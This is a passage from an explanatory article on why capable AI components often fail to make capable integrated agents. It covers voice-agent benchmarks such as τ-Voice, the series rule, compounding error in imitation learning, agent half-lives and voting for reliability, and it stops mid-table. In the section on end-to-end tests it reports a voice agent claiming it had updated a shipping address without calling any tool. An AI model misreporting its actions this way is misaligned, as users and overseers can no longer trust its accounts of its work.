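# Why capable AI components often fail to yield capable integrated agents

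## Components, agents and how each is tested

Many AI systems do jobs that call for several abilities at once. An automated telephone agent has to recognise speech, work out what the caller wants, look up and change company records, and reply. A coding agent has to find the right file, understand it, edit it and run the tests. Researchers and companies usually measure such abilities one at a time, but many systems that score well on those tests do much worse on whole tasks. This shortfall matters to anyone who buys such a system or tries to judge from test scores how dangerous one might be.

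A *component* is a part of an AI system with a job of its own. It may be a separate piece of software, such as a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. It may also be a single skill of one model. A large language model (a program such as GPT or Claude, trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) can plan, do arithmetic and write database queries, and testers can score each of those skills separately. An engineer who suspects the speech recogniser is causing problems can replace it and see whether the system works better, but there is no comparable way to replace a model's planning without changing anything else.

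### What turns a model into an agent

On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops. To make it act, developers wrap it in a *harness*, which is software that gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, carries out the tool requests the model writes, feeds the results back, and controls when the run ends. The tools may be a web search, a customer database or a program that runs code. The harness also manages memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, the text from the current run that the model can still read, from long-term memory, which sits in outside storage until the harness fetches it. In its broad and simplest sense, "harness" means everything except the model. Some developers use it only for the loop that runs the model and call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold",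 while others treat the two words as synonyms.

An agent also needs an environment, something whose state changes when the agent acts. If an agent cancels the wrong order in a database, it must then work with the changed records, whereas an exam question stays the same whatever the student writes. An *integrated agent* is a system that combines components to carry out a whole task by acting in an environment over many steps. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools for taking discretionary actions.

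The harness can make a large difference to the score. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks with one harness and 79.8% with another. Some of that difference may come from how much computation developers let the model spend on an answer, a setting that benchmark reports often omit. Still, the figure people quote as the model's score measures the model and harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about any test of "an agent".

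### A voice assistant and a research agent

In the traditional design of a voice assistant, one program detects when the caller starts and stops speaking, and a recogniser turns the speech into text. A language model reads the text, decides what to do and calls tools. A synthesiser then reads the model's reply aloud. This chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser, linked by text, is called a *cascade*. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends it to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or replace a stage independently. But the language model never receives the sound, so if the recogniser writes down the wrong name, the model has only the wrong name to work with.

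An *audio-native model* takes in and produces speech directly, with no separate transcription stage, so recognition, reasoning and speaking become skills of one model. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested hybrid systems, in which a model takes in audio directly but a separate synthesiser produces the speech.

Some voice systems are also *full-duplex*, meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time, while half-duplex systems can only do one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-Live is full-duplex, but it hands harder reasoning and all tool use to a separate model in the background, so a request can still go wrong in the handoff between them. In its guide to testing such agents, OpenAI tells developers to check whether the speaking model passed on the right work, whether the background model did it, and whether the caller then heard an accurate report of the result.

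The research agent works without a caller. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, gave coding agents an analysis that starts with video of fruit flies and ends with a statistical test. The flies come from an optogenetics experiment, in which researchers use light to switch chosen nerve cells on or off, and the question is whether doing so changes how the flies walk. The analysis has seven stages:

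1. follow each fly's body through the video;
2. convert the paths to a common coordinate system and clean up frames where tracking failed;
3. compute measures of behaviour from the paths;
4. classify, frame by frame, whether each fly is walking forward;
5. locate 21 points on each fly's body;
6. divide each leg's movement into time on the ground and time in the air;
7. test whether the time on the ground differs between each of ten genetic lines and a control group.

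Later stages depend on the tracker's output. If the tracker swaps the identities of two flies when they cross, the later stages receive paths that each combine the movements of both flies.

Horstmann and colleagues use both single-stage and end-to-end tasks. In the single-stage tasks, an agent builds one stage of the analysis from inputs the researchers supply. In the end-to-end tasks, it gets the raw data and must produce the whole analysis, with either instructions for all seven stages or only a description of the scientific goal. An agent that fixes software bugs also works through stages (read the report, find the file, edit, run the tests, read the errors, edit again), but the model mostly picks the order as it goes.

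### One telephone call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for telephone agents, describes a phone call that goes wrong near the start. A customer calls to change something on an account. The line is noisy and the accent unfamiliar, the agent gets the customer's name wrong, and the identity check fails.

Suppose the agent is a cascade and the caller says, "My name is Anna Nowak and I'd like to change the address on my order." The recogniser writes "Novak", getting one word in fifteen wrong. Word error rate, the standard measure of speech recognition, divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words spoken, which here gives a little under 7%. This is an ordinary score. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 recognisers on recordings of workplace speech and found a median of 6.9%.

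The agent asks for a postcode and records it correctly. The language model writes a request to the customer database for Anna Novak at that postcode. The request is correct given the text the model received, but the database finds no such customer.

Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a plain-language account from the company behind the benchmark, breaks what follows into three questions. Does the agent ask the caller to spell her name? Does it take the letters down correctly? Does it then repair the failed identity check, or lose track of corrections spread over several turns? Suppose the agent asks and gets all five letters right. The model now has a wrong surname, a postcode and five separate letters, each from a different turn, and a request to change an address that nobody has mentioned since the call began. It has to work out that the letters replace only the surname, run the check again with the old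 first name and postcode, and then go back to the address. If it sends "Novak" again, the check fails again and the address on Anna Nowak's order isn't changed.

Every part of this system could do well on a separate test. The recogniser got fourteen of fifteen words right, and then all five letters. The language model would have sent a correct request if it had been given the customer's correct name in writing. Ray and colleagues conclude that separate tests of speech recognition, dialogue tracking and tool use cannot detect this kind of failure.

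A tester who scores names separately will find the misheard ones, but the usual score, word error rate, hides them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems and found that, in English, every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. The worst gap, 9.7 percentage points for the Deepgram recogniser without its custom-vocabulary option, added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate, because names made up just 183 of 10,776 words. It was also the only gap that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Baumgartner and colleagues found something similar for names, email addresses, codes and other values that have to be exactly right. The recogniser with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, got every such value right in only 50.3% of recordings, while one with a rate of 5.9% did so in 68.7%. Only 18 of their 1,482 values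 were names of people or teams, so the result is better evidence about the choice of measure than about names.

A test that supplies the correct name doesn't test the repair, because the agent needs to make one only after its own earlier mistake. A tester could write a conversation containing the mistake and ask the model to continue it, but would have to guess which mistakes this agent makes and how it words its questions after making them. Such mistakes are common. Ray and colleagues examined a sample of failed calls and found that the identity check was the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, which blocked every later step of the task.

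### Component benchmarks and end-to-end tests

A *component benchmark* scores one component or skill in isolation, on clean inputs that the tester supplies. One example is Big Bench Audio, which Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes as 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, such as counting the fruits in a list of possessions. The model answers each question once, another model marks the answer right or wrong, and a mistake on one question does not affect the next.

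In an end-to-end test, much of the agent's input is its own earlier output. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of the τ-Voice benchmark, in which a simulated customer calls about a flight, a purchase or a phone contract and the agent has tools for changing the company's records. The result depends mainly on the final state of those records. Anthropic explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In one of the calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the agent said it had updated the shipping address without having called a tool.

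In the test by Bogavelli and colleagues, a single missing or extra change to the database fails the task. But checking the final state doesn't catch errors in what the agent says. An agent can leave the database exactly right and still read out the wrong confirmation code or misstate a fee, so the researchers score these errors separately.

Some tests fall between component tests and tests of whole agents. In τ-Entity, from Artificial Analysis, the agent calls a simulated customer to collect a single missing value, such as a name or a medication, and decides for itself when to ask for a spelling or read the value back. The test covers the skill that failed in the Nowak call, including some of the repair, but without the rest of the task.

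An end-to-end test score shows that something failed but gives little help in finding which component to fix, as Gorinova and colleagues point out for coding agents. Anna Nowak's unchanged address would look the same in the records whether the recogniser had garbled the letters or the model had recorded them properly and then ignored them.

*End-to-end performance* is the share of whole tasks that an agent completes correctly, judged by the final result. Testers usually report it as *pass@1*, the share completed on a single attempt. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a pass@1 of 75% does not mean that it reliably handles three quarters of its tasks. If it has a 75% chance of passing a given task on each attempt, its chance of passing three times in a row is about 42%.

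The *integration gap* is how far measured end-to-end performance falls below the performance expected from the component scores under a stated rule of combination. The size of the gap depends on the rule. If a system has three stages that succeed 95%, 90% and 90% of the time, and it completes 70% of its tasks, multiplying the stage scores gives an expected 77% and a gap of 7 points. Expecting the system to do as well as its weakest stage gives a gap of 20 points. The gap can also be negative, because an agent may recover from a component's error, for example by asking a caller to spell a word that its speech recogniser got wrong.

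The same difficulty arises when developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack standards, and that some problems may appear only in real use. If a model scores well on separate tests of the skills that a harmful task requires, testers still have to judge how likely an agent built on that model is to be able to carry out the whole task. If today's agent fails at the whole task, they have to judge how much reassurance to take from that, since a better harness or the next model might close the gap.

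## What theory predicts when parts are joined

The usual rule for combining component scores is the *series rule*, which engineers use for machines that stop if any one part fails. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. When each step succeeds 95% of the time, about 90% of attempts get through two steps and about 36% get through twenty. If the steps have different success rates, the chance of completing the task is the product of those rates.

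A system completes a task half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, so the length of that task is n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 693 |

Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the 50% length by ten, where the 50% length is the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without failure. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length.

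People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue instead that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Their test requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words, and it has to look up a list of those words and add their numbers. The longest list that each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the series rule held exactly, those lengths would correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step.

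An ordinary component benchmark would miss a difference that small. Even accuracies of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart on a 100-question test, because the weaker system still has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

The series rule assumes that failures are independent, that nothing repairs them, and that each part works as well inside the system as it did in its own test. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the system may then be more or less reliable than the rule predicts.

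### When failures coincide

If a system needs all three of its parts to succeed, and each part succeeds on 90 of the same 100 tasks, the system completes between 70 and 90 tasks. It completes 90 if all three parts fail on the same ten tasks, and 70 if no two parts fail on the same task, because the failures then cover 30 tasks. If the parts fail independently, the expected number is about 73, close to the bottom of the range.

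Whatever the pattern of dependence, the success rate of the whole lies between max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of the p's. These bounds are too wide to help much with long tasks. For twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, they are 0 and 0.95.

A system's position in the range depends partly on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose each task has twenty steps. Half the tasks are easy, with steps that never fail, and half are hard, with steps that each succeed 90% of the time. The average step success rate is 95%, so the series rule predicts that the system will complete 36% of tasks. It actually completes all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Its integration gap under the series rule is therefore negative, even though it corrected no errors. A tester who runs all the component tests on the same tasks can measure how much the failures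 overlap instead of assuming they are independent.

### When the system repairs its mistakes

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the system repairs a fraction r of its failed steps before they do damage, the effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.95 and r at 0.8, that is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The chance of completing twenty steps rises from 0.36 to 0.82, and the task length at which the system succeeds half the time rises from 14 steps to 69. Cutting every component's error rate to a fifth would have the same effect.

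The repair rate is itself a product of several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tests language models on mathematics problems, separates noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. An agent that managed each of these 90% of the time, independently, would repair only 73% of its errors. Sometimes the environment reveals the error. In the Nowak call, the failed identity check shows that some detail is wrong, and the agent has to work out which. If the recogniser had instead misheard the new address, the database would have accepted it, and the error would have gone unnoticed until the parcel went astray.

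Checking can also do harm. If an agent changes a fraction f of its correct steps into errors, the effective rate becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. With f at 5% and the other numbers as before, this is 0.94, slightly worse than not checking.

Sinha and colleagues tried a version of this on their adding task, this time with one word per turn and a running total. They told models to re-check the previous total before adding the next number. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their input space and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the re-check. Results are more encouraging for agents that get feedback from their environment. The research organisation METR read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software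 Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

### Clean inputs and real ones

If three parts each succeed 90% of the time when working on one another's outputs, the whole will succeed at least 70% of the time. Component benchmarks use clean inputs instead, so three benchmark scores of 90% don't guarantee this lower bound.

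The bound holds if every output that counts as right is identical to what the tester would have supplied, because a part then receives a bad input only after another part has failed. But many tests accept outputs that the next part cannot use. Suppose a speech recogniser passes its test on 90 of 100 calls, and the test allows one wrong word per call. If the wrong word is the customer's name in 40 of those 90 calls, and the agent never asks for a spelling, at most 50 calls can succeed, however good the language model and the database are.

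Correct outputs can also cause errors just by adding more text. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each of 100 chains had two versions, one with 24 steps and one that continued to 48, and the model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one, although those steps were the same in both.

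A repeat of the experiment shows that earlier mistakes weren't the cause. Among attempts with no errors so far, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended there and 13.4% when it went on to step 48. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the loss was about 32 percentage points, and the lists accounted for roughly half of it. These results show that a step's success rate can depend on the rest of the task, but both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to working agents.

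A combined task may also need a skill that nobody tested. Sinha and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when each skill was tested separately. When the models had to keep a running total over many turns, answering directly without written reasoning, even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If it did each lookup and each addition with 99% accuracy, it would get all thirty operations right at least 70% of the time. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the difference to having to keep track of the total while also looking up numbers.

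They also found that the more errors a model's history contained, the worse it did on the new step, even though the scoring didn't penalise it for starting from a wrong total. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories, but were still affected by errors in them. The effect makes no difference to a task that fails at the first mistake, but in other tasks it makes repair less likely and lets one mistake lead to many. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

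Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on language-model agents and concluded that competence at sub-skills "does not reliably compose into end-to-end success". They chose papers that analyse agents' errors or question benchmarks, so the review is better evidence that the problem recurs than of its typical size.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

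The best-known theorem about systems whose outputs affect their later inputs comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose the expert is a driver who keeps the car near the middle of the road. When a program trained on the recordings drifts a little to one side, it encounters a view that no recording contains, steers badly, and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

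Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step, on average, in the situations the expert meets, and the task has T steps. Until its first mistake, the program meets the same situations as the expert, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. After that, it may be in situations the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, for a total of at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

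With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, independent errors would give 0.1 mistakes per run on average, while the bound allows 10. Doubling the steps to 200 doubles the first figure to 0.2 but quadruples the second to 40. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of the number of steps, so better mathematics alone cannot remove the square. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

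The Tε in this argument is the same dependence bound as before. If each of twenty steps fails 1% of the time, at most 20% of runs include a failure. So for a task that a single failure ruins, Ross and Bagnell's result predicts no higher a failure rate than the earlier arithmetic. The square of T matters for tasks like driving, where a run can go a little wrong or very wrong.

If an expert could quickly recover from the program's mistakes, the total extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive. Ross and colleagues let u stand for the extra cost of one mistake if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert can return the car to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is small however long the drive is. Over a drive of T steps, the total extra cost is then at most uTε. But ε now has to be the program's error rate in the situations it gets itself into,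 and recordings of good driving provide little information about that rate. Their method, DAgger, collects the missing examples. The program drives, the expert marks the right action at each point, and the program trains on the old and new examples together. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

Even without this extra help, the shortfall from the expert need not grow with the square of the run's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The shortfall grows only in proportion to length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program uses one set of learned parameters for every step. If rewards are also scaled so that longer runs can't receive more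 in total, the shortfall need not grow at all, and it didn't in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The proof assumes that the program can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

Errors can also grow faster for robots than Ross and Bagnell's bound suggests. Steering angles and joint movements vary continuously, so a robot's imitation of a demonstrated action is almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that would settle by itself after a small disturbance. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this.

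### Does an agent have a half-life?

It is often unclear what counts as one step of an agent's work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured tasks by the time a person would need to do them, as METR does when it reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, which is the series rule with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the length at which it reaches 50% is the agent's half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

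The model has only one adjustable number per agent. It predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% length, and that its 99% length is about one seventieth of its 50% length.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% length of 59 minutes. From this, the curve predicts an 80% length of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But across models, METR's 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than its 50% lengths, while a constant failure rate implies about three times. The curve didn't fit human results well either. People completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than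 20%.

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had modelled the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

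The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than those the agent completes half the time. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks and its failure rate is constant, it would complete 6% of forty-hour tasks and be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, it would complete 20% of forty-hour tasks but be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, and gives a task length for 99% reliability about twenty times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

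The failure rate may only appear to decline, as Ord had noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 160 minutes on easy ones, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each at every length. The agent completes 73% of the 10-minute tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would complete less than 1% of the 160-minute tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them easy. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall, although the rate is constant within every task.

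Zhao proved that such mixtures can produce any curve of the kind that had persuaded Ord. These curves are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task. If hidden differences in difficulty decide most outcomes, repeated runs of the same task will usually agree, so the amount of agreement helps to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs found evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. Results from the newer release were similar but less consistent, and the effect disappeared there when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

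Even this method assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, which wasn't true in Zhao's own arithmetic experiment. Agents may fail at long tasks because the risk of failure builds up as they work, or because long tasks are harder from the start. Final outcomes alone generally can't distinguish these explanations, so Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points during the task.

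### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Systems can carry out long tasks even when their parts fail now and then, as computers and telephone networks do. The mathematician John von Neumann explained how in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). His method runs several copies of each element and passes on the majority output. The elements that count the votes can fail too, so von Neumann put voting throughout the network to remove errors before they build up. With enough copies, the chance that the whole network fails becomes as small as one likes, provided that each element fails rarely enough and independently of the others.

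If three independent copies of a step each succeed 95% of the time and the voting itself is perfect, the majority is correct 99.3% of the time. Voting at each of twenty steps raises the chance that they all succeed from 36% to 86%, and using five copies raises it to 98%. Voting only at the end is much less effective. Each complete run succeeds 36% of the time, and if the failed runs all reach the same wrong answer, the majority of three runs is right only 29% of the time.

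*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a correct strategy, but no earlier history. For each move, the researchers sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

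If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With an error rate of one in a thousand, a system without voting would make about a thousand mistakes over the puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead at every move gives about a 35% chance of finishing without error, and a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. With a three-vote lead, the team's system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only modestly more votes per step.

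Voting works only if the copies don't share their mistakes. If one error in five is common to all copies of a 95% reliable step, no amount of voting can raise that step's reliability above 99%, or the chance of getting all twenty steps right above 82%. If three copies of a recogniser all misread a name as "Novak", the vote will return "Novak". Meyerson and colleagues used a single model throughout and found that it went wrong far more often than usual on some moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

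Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma3 12B on their adding task, improving results only marginally. One likely reason is that the model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so every vote at a given turn started from the same history. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped considerably more than voting.

The system also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A vote can do this only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one and a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is easier for a move in a puzzle than for a paragraph or a plan. With a reliable checker, one correct attempt among many is enough. Albayaydh and colleagues describe how checking helped on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about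 10%, but the best system that combined a model with formal checking software reached about 65%.

Restarting from a checked intermediate result can also keep the later steps of a long task from becoming harder. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the model's error rate returned to roughly that of a short chain. The correct value had to come from outside the model. Meyerson and colleagues likewise gave their system the strategy and the division into single moves. They got promising early results when models divided up large multiplications themselves, but it remains unclear how many real tasks can be split into small steps whose answers a vote or a checker can settle.

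## The same tasks by text and by voice

Ray and colleagues at the software company Sierra and Princeton University built τ-Voice to measure how much of an agent's performance on written tasks remains when the customer phones instead of typing. The benchmark reuses 278 tasks from an existing text benchmark: 114 for a retailer, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. A retail task may combine a return, an exchange and a change of address, and some customers change their minds halfway through. The tools, company policies and check on the final database are the same in both versions, so a difference in scores can't come from easier tasks or more lenient marking.

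### The simulated caller

A program simulates the customer. The language model GPT-4.1 writes each line from a description of what the customer wants, adding an occasional "um" and writing "at" instead of "@". A synthesiser speaks the line in one of seven voices, and other software adds background sound and reduces the audio to telephone quality. The customer and agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so both can talk at once. While the agent speaks, language models decide every two seconds whether the customer should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". Simulated time stops while they decide, so using a slow, capable model doesn't delay the customer's responses.

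In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent, calls from a quiet place and never interrupts. In the realistic condition, callers have varied accents and background noise, and about 2% of the audio is lost in transmission. They also cough, interrupt, and say "hold on" to someone else in the room.

The simulated caller is still easier to deal with than many real ones. It is patient, has a perfect memory, and reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening to them. The researchers also told every agent to ask for names, email addresses and identifiers letter by letter, and to ask again if the identity check failed. The agents therefore already had instructions for the fix that Anna Nowak's call needed and only had to follow them.

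Three audio-native systems took the test. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on a single attempt, with clean scores before realistic ones.

| System | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI, voice | 48 / 39 | 46 / 36 | 58 / 40 | 51 / 38 |
| OpenAI, voice | 71 / 45 | 48 / 40 | 28 / 21 | 49 / 35 |
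| Google, voice | 45 / 30 | 28 / 30 | 20 / 18 | 31 / 26 |

On average, the voice agents completed 31–51% of the tasks in the clean condition and 26–38% in the realistic one, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working by text.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the text model used for comparison. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4.1 does not. In telecom, GPT-5 scored 56 points higher than GPT-4.1, and xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points on clean calls. If GPT-4.1 fails two out of three telecom tasks when it reads the customer's words, speech is unlikely to be the main reason voice agents fail them.

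In retail, OpenAI's voice agent came within five points of GPT-4.1 on clean calls, but its score fell 26 points on realistic ones. That drop is easier to interpret than the gap with GPT-4.1 because both scores come from the same model. Ray and colleagues ran the retail calls twice, and the drop from clean to realistic calls was statistically significant for all three voice agents.

### Noise, accents and turn-taking

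Ray and colleagues added one kind of difficulty at a time to the clean retail calls to see which kinds lowered performance. "Turn-taking" here covers interruptions, coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people.

| Retail tasks completed (%) | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Noise only | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Turn-taking only | 33 | 57 | 52 |
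| All three (realistic) | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, by 10 points, followed by turn-taking at 7 and noise at 4. But the effects varied widely between agents. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only one, while turn-taking was the largest single factor for Google's and OpenAI's agents.

The three effects don't simply add up. Adding the separate losses predicts realistic scores of about 28% for Google, 41% for OpenAI and 32% for xAI. Applying the series rule to sources of difficulty instead of steps means multiplying the shares of the clean score that remain after each one. This predicts about 29%, 45% and 31%, which is very close to the actual scores for Google and OpenAI. Both predictions are too low for xAI's agent, which did better with all three difficulties (39%) than with accents alone (30%). That difference is ten tasks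 out of 114, and some of it may be chance because agents' answers vary from run to run.

Bogavelli and colleagues point out another weakness in the accent result. Changing the accent in τ-Voice also changes the simulated person and their manner of speaking. Ray and colleagues themselves call the accent findings only indicative, because a synthesiser produced the accents.

One call illustrates the turn-taking losses. A customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address, and Google's agent asks which to do first. The customer cuts in with "Jigsaw first." The agent stops talking, as it should, but then says nothing for five seconds. A little later, the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent breaks off its question to reply, "Sure, take your time."

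This trouble differed from system to system. On realistic calls, OpenAI's agent always responded when it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response. xAI's agent was much better at ignoring those sounds, but it interrupted the caller almost once per turn.

### Why the calls failed

Two reviewers then labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls, which Ray and colleagues had chosen from two groups of tasks. Two text models had both completed the tasks in the first group, but most of the voice agents failed them even on clean calls. The reviewers attributed 13 of the 43 failures in this group to the agent's logic and 10 to transcription. The agent made something up in 6, ran out of time in 4 and stopped responding in 1. In the other 9, the simulated caller made the error.

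The second group contained tasks that most of the voice agents completed on clean calls but failed on realistic ones. Logic and transcription errors each accounted for 16 of the 48 failures, although one would expect mishearing to cause most of them.

Counting only the first critical error should, if anything, overstate the share of transcription errors, because the agent usually has to take down a name or an email address at the start of the call. Yet logical errors were at least as common in both groups. The researchers picked tasks on which performance had dropped, so these proportions aren't typical of all failed calls. But better speech recognition alone would still leave many of these calls failing. It is harder to explain why agents made so many logical errors on tasks that text models could do.

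### Speech or a weaker model?

The comparison with GPT-5 changes several things at once. The voice agents run on different models, which may reason less well in any medium. A text agent can also think for as long as it needs, while a caller who hears nothing for twenty seconds may hang up. The wording differs too, because the simulated caller hesitates and speaks more tersely than the text customer writes. Ray and colleagues tested no cascades. A cascade built around GPT-5 would have kept the text model and changed only how words reached it and left it.

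Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing control in *From Text to Voice*. They took 313 requests from Confetti, a text benchmark of customer requests that call for a tool, and turned them into speech using three synthesisers with two voices each. The same models then handled each request as text, as speech, and as a transcript from a separate speech recogniser, which is how a cascade would receive it.

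| Confetti score (%) | Text | Speech | Transcript of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
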